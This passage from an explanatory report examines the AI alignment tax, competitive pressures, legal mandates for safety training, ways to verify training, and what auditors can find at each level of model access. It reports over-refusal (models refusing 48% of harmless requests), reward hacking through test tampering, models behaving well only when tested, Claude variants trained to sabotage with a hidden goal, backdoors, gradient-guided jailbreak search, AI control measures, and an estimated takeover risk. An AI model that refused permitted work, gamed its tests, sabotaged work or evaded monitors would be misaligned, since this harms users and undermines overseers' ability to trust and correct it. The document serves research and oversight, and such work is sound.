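The correction reduced the loss in instruction-following from 7.0 points to 1.3, but increased training time by 61%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. By the formula, this is a large cut in the alignment tax. For a developer, the smaller capability loss is probably worth the extra time in a short training run, but the decision is harder for a very large one.

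The measured tax also depends on which test a researcher uses. Ordinary fine-tuning left the same Qwen model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unchanged at 34.18, so a researcher who used only that test would have found no tax.

The formula's θ_pre refers to a pretrained model, but the experiments started from a chat model that had already been through post-training. So they measured the alignment tax of adding more safety training, which could be quite different from the tax of aligning a model from scratch.

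### Costs that capability tests miss

Mathematics and coding tests can understate how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness, because they almost never give it a reason to refuse. The R1-Distill-7B model in the table lost only 0.7 points on such tests after safety training. But when Sun, Liu and colleagues gave it harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 48% of them, up from 5% before the training. Further training on harmless requests lowered this to 22%, while average safety scores fell from 99 to 96.

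Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for this kind of loss in six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They took four open-weight models and compared each with a copy whose weights they had altered to disable refusals. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two gave the more helpful answer to requests that sound risky but are harmless. The safety cost in a language *L* is the probability that the judge prefers the altered copy,

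Cost_L = *P*(altered copy preferred | *L*),

and the extra burden on speakers of that language is Cost_L − Cost_English.

The alignment tax was higher in most of the other languages than in English, and in many cases safety training also protected their speakers less against harmful answers. The model Qwen3-32B seemed to have a low tax in some languages only because its safety training had little effect there. Refusals explained only part of the tax. On two of the three sets of requests, differences in refusal rates were mostly close to zero, yet the judge still preferred the altered copies, mainly because their answers were more practical and more comprehensive. An altered copy is an imperfect stand-in for a model that never had safety training, so the exact size of the tax is uncertain. Still, a developer that tests mostly in English could easily miss the tax on customers who use other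 languages.

### When the tax is negative

R1-Distill-14B gained half a point overall after training, so its tax is zero under Sun, Liu and colleagues' definition, max(0, score before − score after). The gain is hard to interpret because the training mixed safety examples with mathematics, code and general problems. When the team left out the general problems in a test on the 7B model, its scores were 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 3.6 points lower in coding. A fairer comparison would be with a model given the same extra reasoning practice but no safety training, which a developer could also have produced.

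When the team applied the method to the full 671-billion-weight R1, using 1,024 specialised chips, the model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell, from 86.6 to 85.3.

InstructGPT is a more convincing case. A base model is hard to use because it isn't trained to help. Leike reports that, on prompts from OpenAI's users, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training a model to do what people ask made it safer in some respects and much more useful. Leike cautions that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might have imposed an alignment tax.

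Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when a developer trains for one and then the other. The later results count against that, at least for small models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also warns against assuming an unavoidable loss, because studies of the tax measure different things. The experiments do show that clumsy safety training can severely damage a model's capabilities and that careful training can do much less damage. They don't show how much capability a given method would take from a leading closed model, which only the developer can measure.

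### Why a worthwhile tax can go unpaid

Suppose that a system has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident and that a safer training method would cut this to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $10 billion and other people $90 billion. (These figures are invented.) By using the method, the developer can expect to save 0.01 × $10 billion = $0.1 billion, while society as a whole, including the developer, can expect to save 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

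If the method costs $0.4 billion, it is a bargain for society and a bad investment for the developer. In general, a developer that cares only about its own losses pays a tax *c* when

*c* < Δ*p* × *L*_dev,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in risk and *L*_dev is the developer's own loss. Society benefits whenever

*c* < Δ*p* × (*L*_dev + *L*_others).

Every method that costs between $0.1 billion and $1 billion falls between these limits, and goes unused although it would be worth the money.

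Either of Christiano's strategies could help. Researchers might find a version of the method that costs less than $0.1 billion. A donor could cover just over $0.3 billion of the cost, a court could raise the developer's expected saving to $1 billion by making it liable for all of the harm, or a government could require the method by law.

Developers may also care about other people's losses. If this developer counts each dollar that others lose as *w* dollars of its own, its benefit is $0.1 billion + *w* × $0.9 billion, and it pays the $0.4 billion when *w* is more than one third. But a developer that cares about others may still decline if it underestimates the risk. Suppose it thinks the risk is 0.2% when it is really 2%. Halving 0.2% appears to save society only $0.1 billion, so even a developer that counts others' losses as fully as its own would decline. Evidence about the risk can therefore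 change a developer's decision without changing its values or the cost of the method.

### What competition adds

Competition can keep a developer from adopting a method it would otherwise want. If the accident figures stay the same but the method costs only $80 million, a developer without rivals adopts it, since it expects to save $100 million. Now suppose the developer has a rival in the same position, and whichever one adopts the method alone loses $50 million in business to the other, perhaps because its model refuses more requests. The table gives the first developer's net gain in millions of dollars.

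| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | +20 | −30 |
| Developer does not adopt | +50 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer makes more money by not adopting. The rival faces the same choice, so neither adopts, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The $50 million moves from one company to the other, so it isn't a loss to society.

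This result depends on customers noticing the difference. If the method takes only engineers' time, customers have no direct reason to leave, and if they prefer the safer model, the $50 million goes to its developer instead. Leike gives DALL·E 2 as a possible example of customers leaving. OpenAI launched the image generator with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and its less restricted rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. He acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the reason.

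Leike expected competition to matter less for AI systems that do safety research inside a company, because those systems don't have to win customers. If the research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, an alignment tax of 1,000% would raise that figure to only 11%. He worried more about delay in this case, since safety research that falls behind the models may come too late to be useful.

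### The safety-usefulness model

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a common way to think about these decisions, and its limits. In the model, a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety. This limit is its safety budget, and within it the developer chooses the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants a safer outcome can invent measures that add more safety for the same sacrifice or try to increase the budget. These options are close to Christiano's two strategies.

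The author describes two situations in which the model works. In the first, the developer has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants more safety, but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor that would be disastrous as a leader is only a year behind. Such a developer would use any spare time well. Oddly, the model implies that helping this developer build more capable AI may increase its safety spending, since a longer lead makes extra speed less valuable to it. The author thinks this effect is weaker than it first appears, because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires and conversation.

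In the other situation, the developer cares less about the risk, but people with influence can win concessions until the total burden on the company reaches some limit. Valuable employees who might quit are the clearest example. They can choose the changes that reduce risk most within that limit, and they work closely enough with the systems to check that the company has made them.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company will accept a 5% slowdown and can choose between two safety measures that would each use all of it. One would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by three percentage points. The other would reduce it by half a point but would look impressive in a report to regulators. The model predicts that the company will pick the more effective measure, but a company that mainly wants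 to satisfy regulators may pick the impressive one.

Redwood's author sees this danger in several kinds of pressure. Employees may have strong opinions that they haven't thought through. Outside assessors have to focus on arguments that their audience will accept. Lawmakers must choose measures in advance and favour those that outsiders can verify, while companies lobby to change the rules. In these cases the author recommends asking how politically feasible a measure is, which depends partly on its burden on the developer and partly on how easy it is to explain and check.

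In principle, a rule that capped total risk and let the company choose its measures would avoid the problem. The author doubts that governments will pass a meaningful one. He expects companies to run roughly a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover per year, and a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a cap. If such a rule does exist, he would expect the companies' risk assessments to be wrong.

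For this reason Redwood Research has favoured AI control, which means restricting and monitoring AI systems so that they can't do serious harm even if they try. Outsiders can evaluate such measures more reliably than they can evaluate whether a model is aligned, and the measures can work even if the developer isn't very committed to them. The developer still has to adopt and pay for them.

The model relies on a company's safety budget, which nobody outside the company can see, and its author doesn't discuss this weakness. Observers can only infer whether the budget was large enough from whether the company adopted a measure. They learn nothing from that decision unless they have some idea of what the measure cost.

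### What developers have adopted

Feedback training is the most successful example of a safety method that developers adopted voluntarily, but it provides little evidence about whether they would make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's customers preferred the trained models, so the company had a commercial reason to use the method whether or not it cared about safety. The same is probably true of its competitors. This history does support reducing the alignment tax, because a safety method that also improves the product doesn't need a safety budget.

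Inoculation prompting is another method that requires little extra work from developers. During reinforcement learning, a model may discover reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task, such as tampering with the tests that check its code. Learning to cheat can make the model misbehave more widely. To prevent this, the developer adds an instruction that permits the hack during training. The model may still learn the hack, but it is less likely to learn to break rules in general. Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that this worked in their experiments and that the company had begun to use it in training Claude.

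The change is little more than a few words in the training prompt, so the safety-usefulness model correctly predicts that a developer with even a small budget would make it. Because the change is so small, it is a weak test of the model. Alignment pretraining would be a better test because it lowered benchmark scores in Geodesic Research's experiments, so a developer would have to give up something that customers can see.

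A pause in training costs far more than either. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral pause commitments. A company that pauses alone is in the worst cell of the table above because it bears the whole cost while its rivals take its customers. Anthropic risked little by making the promise while a pause was a distant possibility, but keeping it became more expensive as competition grew.

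Both versions of Redwood's model can account for this decision. A careful developer in a hurry might drop the commitment because it thinks a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead. A developer with little concern for the risk might drop it because a pause would be a bigger sacrifice than its staff or critics could force it to make. But the two explanations predict different behavior from the company afterward. The careful developer would probably keep adopting less burdensome safety measures and support a pause that also binds its competitors, since it would then keep its position. The less concerned developer would have much less reason to do either.

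OpenAI and Anthropic also reported in 2026 that they had slowed reinforcement learning. Of the decisions considered here, this is the best evidence that leading developers will sometimes accept a noticeable alignment tax. The tax was lost time, which the score formula would not count. The model also predicts this behavior for a developer whose safety budget covers a delay but not a full stop.

But some of that delay may have been in the companies' own interest. A model that learns to game its rewards is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so a developer might slow down to fix it even with no safety budget. Outsiders would have trouble telling how much speed either company gave up, because only the company knows how fast it would otherwise have gone.

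## Requiring a training method by law and checking that it was used

A legislature could require developers to use a safer training method. Competitors under the same law would have to use it too, so a developer would no longer lose customers by being the only one to adopt it. But lawmakers would have to decide what to require, and someone would have to check whether developers had complied.

### Prescribing a method or a result

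A law can require a method, such as filtering certain material out of the training data, or a result, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. Either approach can fail to ensure safety, because no known training method guarantees a safe model and no known test proves that a model is safe.

If a law had required developers to fine-tune reasoning models on examples of refusing harmful requests, both of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned models would have met the requirement. Yet one still answered many harmful questions, and the other lost much of its reasoning ability. A prescribed method also goes out of date. A law written in early 2025 could not have included inoculation prompting, which Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025.

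Rules that require a result rather than a method let developers look for the easiest way to comply, which rewards research that lowers the alignment tax. Their weakness is that they depend on a test, and training can make the test unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have met a cap on blackmail in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas, but its good score came from training on near-copies of the test.

Rules about results, rather than training methods, make most sense for harms that regulators can measure before release. The case for regulating the method is stronger when regulators can't measure the harm, for example because a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Banning a training method is easier to justify than requiring one, because regulators may have good evidence that a practice does harm long before anyone knows which practices are enough to make a model safe.

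### What current rules say about training

The European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers may follow a Code of Practice to meet these obligations or show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models and recalling them, took effect on August 2, 2026.

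The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, which requires signatories to use "appropriate" safety measures that can withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Filtering training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse requests are only two of the Code's eight examples, which also include monitoring outputs and limiting access. A recital states that other ways of reaching equal or better safety deserve recognition.

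The Code mostly requires developers to achieve a result, which they help define. Each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, then decides whether its model meets them. The Code also puts some pressure on training, because signatories accept that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. A training method that became standard practice could therefore be hard to refuse. Signatories also agree not to train on independent evaluators' test runs without permission, which is a definite rule about data. They must describe their training method and data to the EU's AI Office, but only at a high level.

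China's rules cover more of the training process. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect in November 2025. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, a provider must check a random sample and avoid the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider must sample again after collection and filter all the data before training. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the primary measures of quality. The standard suggests safety fine-tuning to achieve this but does not require it.

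The same standard also sets rules for results. At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The threshold applies to the model's outputs before any further processing, so providers can't meet it by adding an output filter and have a strong reason to change the training. Providers must also answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit illegal content, which guards against the excessive refusals that safety training can cause.

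The standard's legal force is unclear. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists it as recommended, not mandatory. However, the standard supports the official registration of AI services, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* linked an earlier draft's training-data provisions to 2023 regulations that govern these services directly. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, doubts that the stricter provisions are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

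A bill in the US state of Tennessee would originally have made it a felony (TACIR, 2026) to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide, provide emotional support or act as a companion, among other things (original text in PPC Land, 2026). Legislators turned the bill into a request for TACIR, a state advisory commission, to study AI. It became law in that form in May 2026, and the study is due by January 31, 2027 (FastDemocracy, 2026).

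None of these rules requires developers to use a particular training objective or algorithm to produce a safer frontier model. The Chinese standard comes closest, but its most specific requirements concern data.

### Liability, insurance and procurement

Governments can also push developers towards safer training without naming a method, by making them liable for accidents. In the earlier invented example, full liability made it worth spending $0.4 billion on a method that cut the risk of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. But this works only if the developer could pay the damages. A company with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the method is worth at most 0.01 × $20 billion = $0.2 billion to it, and it won't adopt the method.

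Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. An insurer that covered the full $100 billion would expect to pay out $2 billion without the method and $1 billion with it, so it could charge a developer that used the method up to $1 billion less. It isn't always clear what insurers currently cover. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require leading AI companies to have explicit cover in public procurement.

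They also want governments to make audits a condition of purchase, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. Purchasing rules can also change the competition between developers. In the earlier example of two rivals, each was $30 million better off not adopting a method, whatever the other did. Government contracts open only to adopters would reverse this if they brought each adopter more than $30 million in profit.

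A court can wait until harm has occurred to determine whether the developer used the method, but an insurer or purchaser needs to know beforehand. Otherwise, a developer could claim the $1 billion discount without spending the $0.4 billion that the method costs.

### Statements, logs and staff

The simplest evidence that a developer used the required method is a signed statement saying so. This costs almost nothing and may give a court grounds to punish a developer who lies, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the statement is true.

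Logs are more useful, especially if the developer doesn't control them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that acts as a neutral observer and records the datasets, settings, software environment and outputs during training. It would not record training done elsewhere. Logs supplied by the developer are easier to fake. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested several statistical methods for spotting dishonest training records. The methods caught strong tampering with the training steps, but invented runs that replayed genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest runs.

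Auditors can also compare the logs with what staff tell them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside a company could assess its training data and the design of its reinforcement learning environments. They would need access to the training pipelines and to observe the people who design and run them. Interviews are probably most reliable when many employees know about a training run, since all of them would have to lie to support a false account. Interviews offer less protection against a change that one or two engineers could make.

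Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit based on records and interviews therefore depends partly on the company's honesty.

Chips might eventually provide better evidence by attesting to the work they have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes designs that could verify which data and training techniques a developer used, and that certain operations did not take place. It rates the approach as still needing research and development.

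### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed checking the training computation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They defined proof-of-training-data as a procedure for a developer to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

The six-step procedure relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, so a developer that has disclosed a file's hash can't later substitute another file.

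1. The developer hashes each item of training data, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ, joins the hashes to a random number *r* of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed: *s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*). Here *H* is the hash function and ∘ means joining strings end to end.
2. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. This stops the developer from choosing a convenient starting point, or from working backwards to a false dataset that would explain the finished model.
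3. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
4. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed and runs a cheap memory test on every segment.
6. The verifier re-runs suspicious or randomly chosen segments from their starting checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones. It allows for small differences, because hardware introduces some noise.

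The memory test works because a model briefly remembers recent training data especially well. For an item *d* and weights *W*, the verifier calculates

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average penalty on held-out text − penalty on *d*.

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped *d* or made up the checkpoint.

In experiments on GPT-2, a small early language model, the test detected even small amounts of missing data. When run on 1% of the training data, it required about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any re-run segments. The test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which items to test. But undeclared data made the weights move unusually far in the affected segment, and re-running that segment exposed the difference. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition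 in a few segments could still go undetected, as could a small change that inserts a backdoor.

If a law required safety training, a developer would therefore find it harder to hide that it had skipped the training than to hide a little extra training that weakened its effect.

### How many segments to re-run

Re-running all the training would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier takes a sample. If the developer altered a share *s* of the segments and the verifier re-runs *k* random ones, the probability of catching at least one altered segment is about

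1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If 1% of a training run's segments were altered and 300 segments chosen at random are re-run, the chance that at least one of them is an altered segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Those 300 segments would be 3% of a run with 10,000 segments and 0.3% of a run with 100,000, so longer runs need a smaller share re-run for the same chance of detection.

Small alterations are much harder to catch. If the developer altered only 0.1% of segments, a verifier who re-ran 300 would catch it 26% of the time and would need to re-run about 3,000 to catch it 95% of the time. A single altered segment among 10,000 would have a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300.

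The formula assumes that the developer commits to its records before the draw and can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. It also assumes that re-running an altered segment always reveals the alteration. If re-running reveals it only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

A verifier that knows where the required training should be can check that part directly instead of sampling at random. Safety fine-tuning can be as short as Huang and colleagues' ten-minute run, so a verifier could re-run all of it. But a developer might undo it just as quickly, perhaps after the last checkpoint it reported. The verifier must also confirm that the public is using the last reported checkpoint and that the records cover all of the model's training.

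*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* partly addresses the problem of undeclared training. Its protocols check whether the work in a data centre has a property found in ordinary use of a model but not in frontier training. A ten-minute fine-tuning run may be too small for this check to detect.

### Newer schemes

Nguyen and colleagues made the order of steps stricter. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer hashes its checkpoints and records the combined hash on a tamper-evident ledger. The random draw then uses a number that didn't exist when the developer recorded the hash, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The developer can delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn, which saves storage.

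*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the verifier's work by having the developer's own machines replay the updates. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of updates. At that rate, a developer that tampers with 300 updates has about a 95% chance of triggering a check, while one that tampers with ten has about a 10% chance. The system reliably detected added and missing data in amounts large enough to matter. But the practical version assumes that the developer can't forge or alter a disguised program running on its own computers, and a large AI company has many people who could try to do so.

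A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust. It lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or data. The usual objection is the computational overhead, which one estimate put at about 500,000 times for training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design with lower overhead for pretraining in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would commit to intermediate results as it trained, devices on the network would record traffic between machines, and the developer would prove only the steps that an auditor picked. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months.

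MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also combines network recording with random sampling, but proposes re-running the samples on isolated machines. MIRI considers zero-knowledge proofs a second option until they mature.

| Scheme | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training compute, plus any re-run segments |
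| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining, mostly for a reference run by the verifier |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None so far; designed for models with hundreds of billions of weights | An estimated 2% to 10% of training cost |

Proofs are closer to being practical for short fine-tuning runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that an existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights, so a thousand steps would take just under three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that link a fine-tuning run to a committed dataset and a declared data policy. A legal requirement to include particular safety examples in supervised fine-tuning might therefore be among the easiest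 training rules to check.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap, because developers use it for much of their safety training. The model generates its own training data during training, so the developer can't hash the data in advance, which Choi and colleagues' procedure requires. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design doesn't cover reinforcement learning yet either.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi et al., 2026) offers a partial solution for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The system it describes proves that a registered reward model produced a given score. Each proof took between 50 and 206 seconds. Proving a million scores one after another would take about 580 days even at the fastest speed, so the system is more suitable for spot checks. Its designers don't claim that it proves the reward model is well trained or aligned.

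### Enforcing a training rule without inspection

Even a perfect proof of training would show only what the developer did, and people can't reliably predict from this what the model learned. A verifier could certify either of Kutasov and colleagues' runs on ethical dilemmas as safety training, although one worked far better than the other. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model did. A regulator with a complete and truthful record of those runs could easily have expected it to behave worse.

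Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the full training of a large language model would take too much computation, so they prove how the finished model performs instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model scored without revealing the weights. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't train on the questions. The auditor could use this to measure how well the model refuses harmful requests. Producing the proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model. This is a form of inspection in which the auditor can be sure which model was tested, and it could help to enforce a result rule.

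A regulator would have to inspect models to enforce a result rule, but in principle it could enforce some method rules without doing so. This would work best for rules about pretraining data or supervised fine-tuning, where the developer can commit to its data in advance and a verifier can re-run the relevant steps. Researchers have tested such checks only on models far smaller than the leading ones. For now, a training rule for Claude or Gemini would have to rely mostly on company records, staff and penalties for lying.

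Even then, a regulator that never inspected the resulting models could not tell if the required method had stopped working. To verify the training, it would also need the developer's data, code and checkpoints, which is far more access than a behavioural test requires. Outsiders would therefore need more cooperation from the developer, or more legal power over it, to enforce a compulsory training method than to only test its models.

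## What inspectors can find at each level of access

Outsiders can test a model's behaviour with little help from its developer, but these tests may miss the most important faults. Some faults may be detectable only by reading the model's activations or searching its training data. If the model is closed, outsiders can't find those faults without the developer's help. In that case, premise 3 (that someone other than the developer can run an inspection tool) holds only for the weaker tools.

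### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the usual names for levels of access, which come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access lets an auditor fine-tune the model and see everything inside it, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change anywhere in the calculation would affect the output). The paper adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results. An auditor can have this information with or without a view of the internals.

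| Access | Methods it permits | Faults an auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question sets, role-played scenarios, jailbreak attempts | Behaviour that needs a rare trigger; deliberate underperformance |
| Grey-box (output probabilities) | The same, plus direct measurement of how likely a given answer is | Behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody tries |
| White-box | The same, plus gradient-guided attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning | Faults whose internal signs no current tool recognises; faults in versions the auditor never received |
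| Outside-the-box | Searching training data, reviewing methods, checking the developer's own tests | What the model actually learned from the data; anything missing from the records |

Researchers disagree about what counts as grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs and system prompts held by a business that deploys someone else's model, without access to the model's internals. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" is therefore hard to interpret.

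### What questioning a model can miss

Casper and colleagues argue against purely black-box audits partly because there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts just 20 tokens long. Testers can only try the ones they think are relevant, so they easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour.

Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The second case is more worrying because the model would comply if someone got past the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box tests also reveal little about the causes of the faults they find, and asking the model to explain itself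 doesn't help much because its stated reasons often differ from what produced the answer.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any audit should have at least black-box access. Outputs are concrete evidence about the system, testers don't need to know how it works, and queries are easy to repeat. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because black-box access can be necessary for a good audit without being enough.

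Black-box testing can work well when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. Anthropic's in-house version of Petri, an automated auditing tool, generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which correctly classified all five within the two hours allowed. The tool's own summaries and average scores flagged only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of transcripts.

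The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and one even wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The researcher also worked for Anthropic and knew what the company's internal coding tasks look like. The models misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's work, so an outsider with exactly the same interface might not have thought to imitate it. (The outsider might still have caught them, since they also sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks.)

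### Output probabilities

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look safe in a small test. An auditor would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. The same calculation applies to checking a training run for rare alterations.

If the developer reveals output probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. The logarithm of that chance is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

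log *P*(answer) = log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁),

where *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on, all for the same prompt. One pass through the model is enough. Charnock and colleagues accordingly expect probabilities to give more accurate estimates than sampling does, which is valuable to a tester with only a few days. But the calculation covers one wording of one answer to one prompt. It doesn't help an auditor who has no idea which prompt or answer to worry about.

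### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures instead of guessing at them. To find a jailbreak, an algorithm uses the model's gradients to estimate which changes to a prompt would most increase the probability of a forbidden answer, tries the most promising ones, and repeats. The resulting prompts are often gibberish that no human tester would write.

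Auditors without white-box access can still get some of its benefits. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were found by running a search on an open-weight model and then sending the resulting text to the closed one. But a closed model that resists these attacks might still fail against attacks found using its own gradients.

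An auditor can also attack the activations directly. If *h* is the model's activations at some layer, the auditor looks for a small disturbance *δ* that makes the model produce something harmful when *h* + *δ* replaces *h*. Some failures are easier to find this way because activations represent ideas more abstractly than text does. A model that behaves well under every disturbance the auditor can find has passed a harder test than one tested only with prompts. But some disturbances may not match any prompt a user could write, so a failure here isn't always a real danger.

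Inspectors who can fine-tune a model can learn what it could do after someone tampers with it. Safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and training on a few new examples can restore it. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or thieves might steal.

Interpretability could in principle provide evidence that a fault is absent, which questioning can't do. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor could find no pandering in thousands of test conversations and still have missed some. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for adjusting its answers. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading activations are imperfect, and a failed classifier might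 only mean that the auditor trained a poor one.

### Training data and records

Some faults are easier to find in the training data than in the model. Casper and colleagues cite reviews of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse-related content that earlier checks had missed. Setting up fine-tuning properly can take weeks or months, so auditors get much further in a short engagement if they can use the developer's own code. Internal test results show what the developer has already covered, and records of design decisions can show whether a fault came from a deliberate shortcut. But even complete records aren't enough to establish what the model learned, as Geodesic Research's pretraining experiments showed.

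Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information and time, and combine all three into access levels (AL). They believe the levels match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Black-box, including versions without safety training or filters | Broad topics in the training data, the system prompt, a list of safety measures, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
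| AL2 ("state of the art") | Adds output probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Adds a detailed account of the developer's test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 ("more innovative") | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and full access to filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

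They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They think leading companies could offer AL2 today. As far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted AL3, which requires white-box access, on a closed model.

The three parts of a level affect one another. Hundreds of pages of documents are of little use if the company gives evaluators only a week, because nobody will have time to read them. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one part can fully replace another. For example, even an evaluator who has the full dataset may find it very hard to detect a backdoor by questioning the model.

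### The hidden-objective game

Auditing games test these claims. One group plants a fault in a model, and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe how it worked and rebuild the model on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

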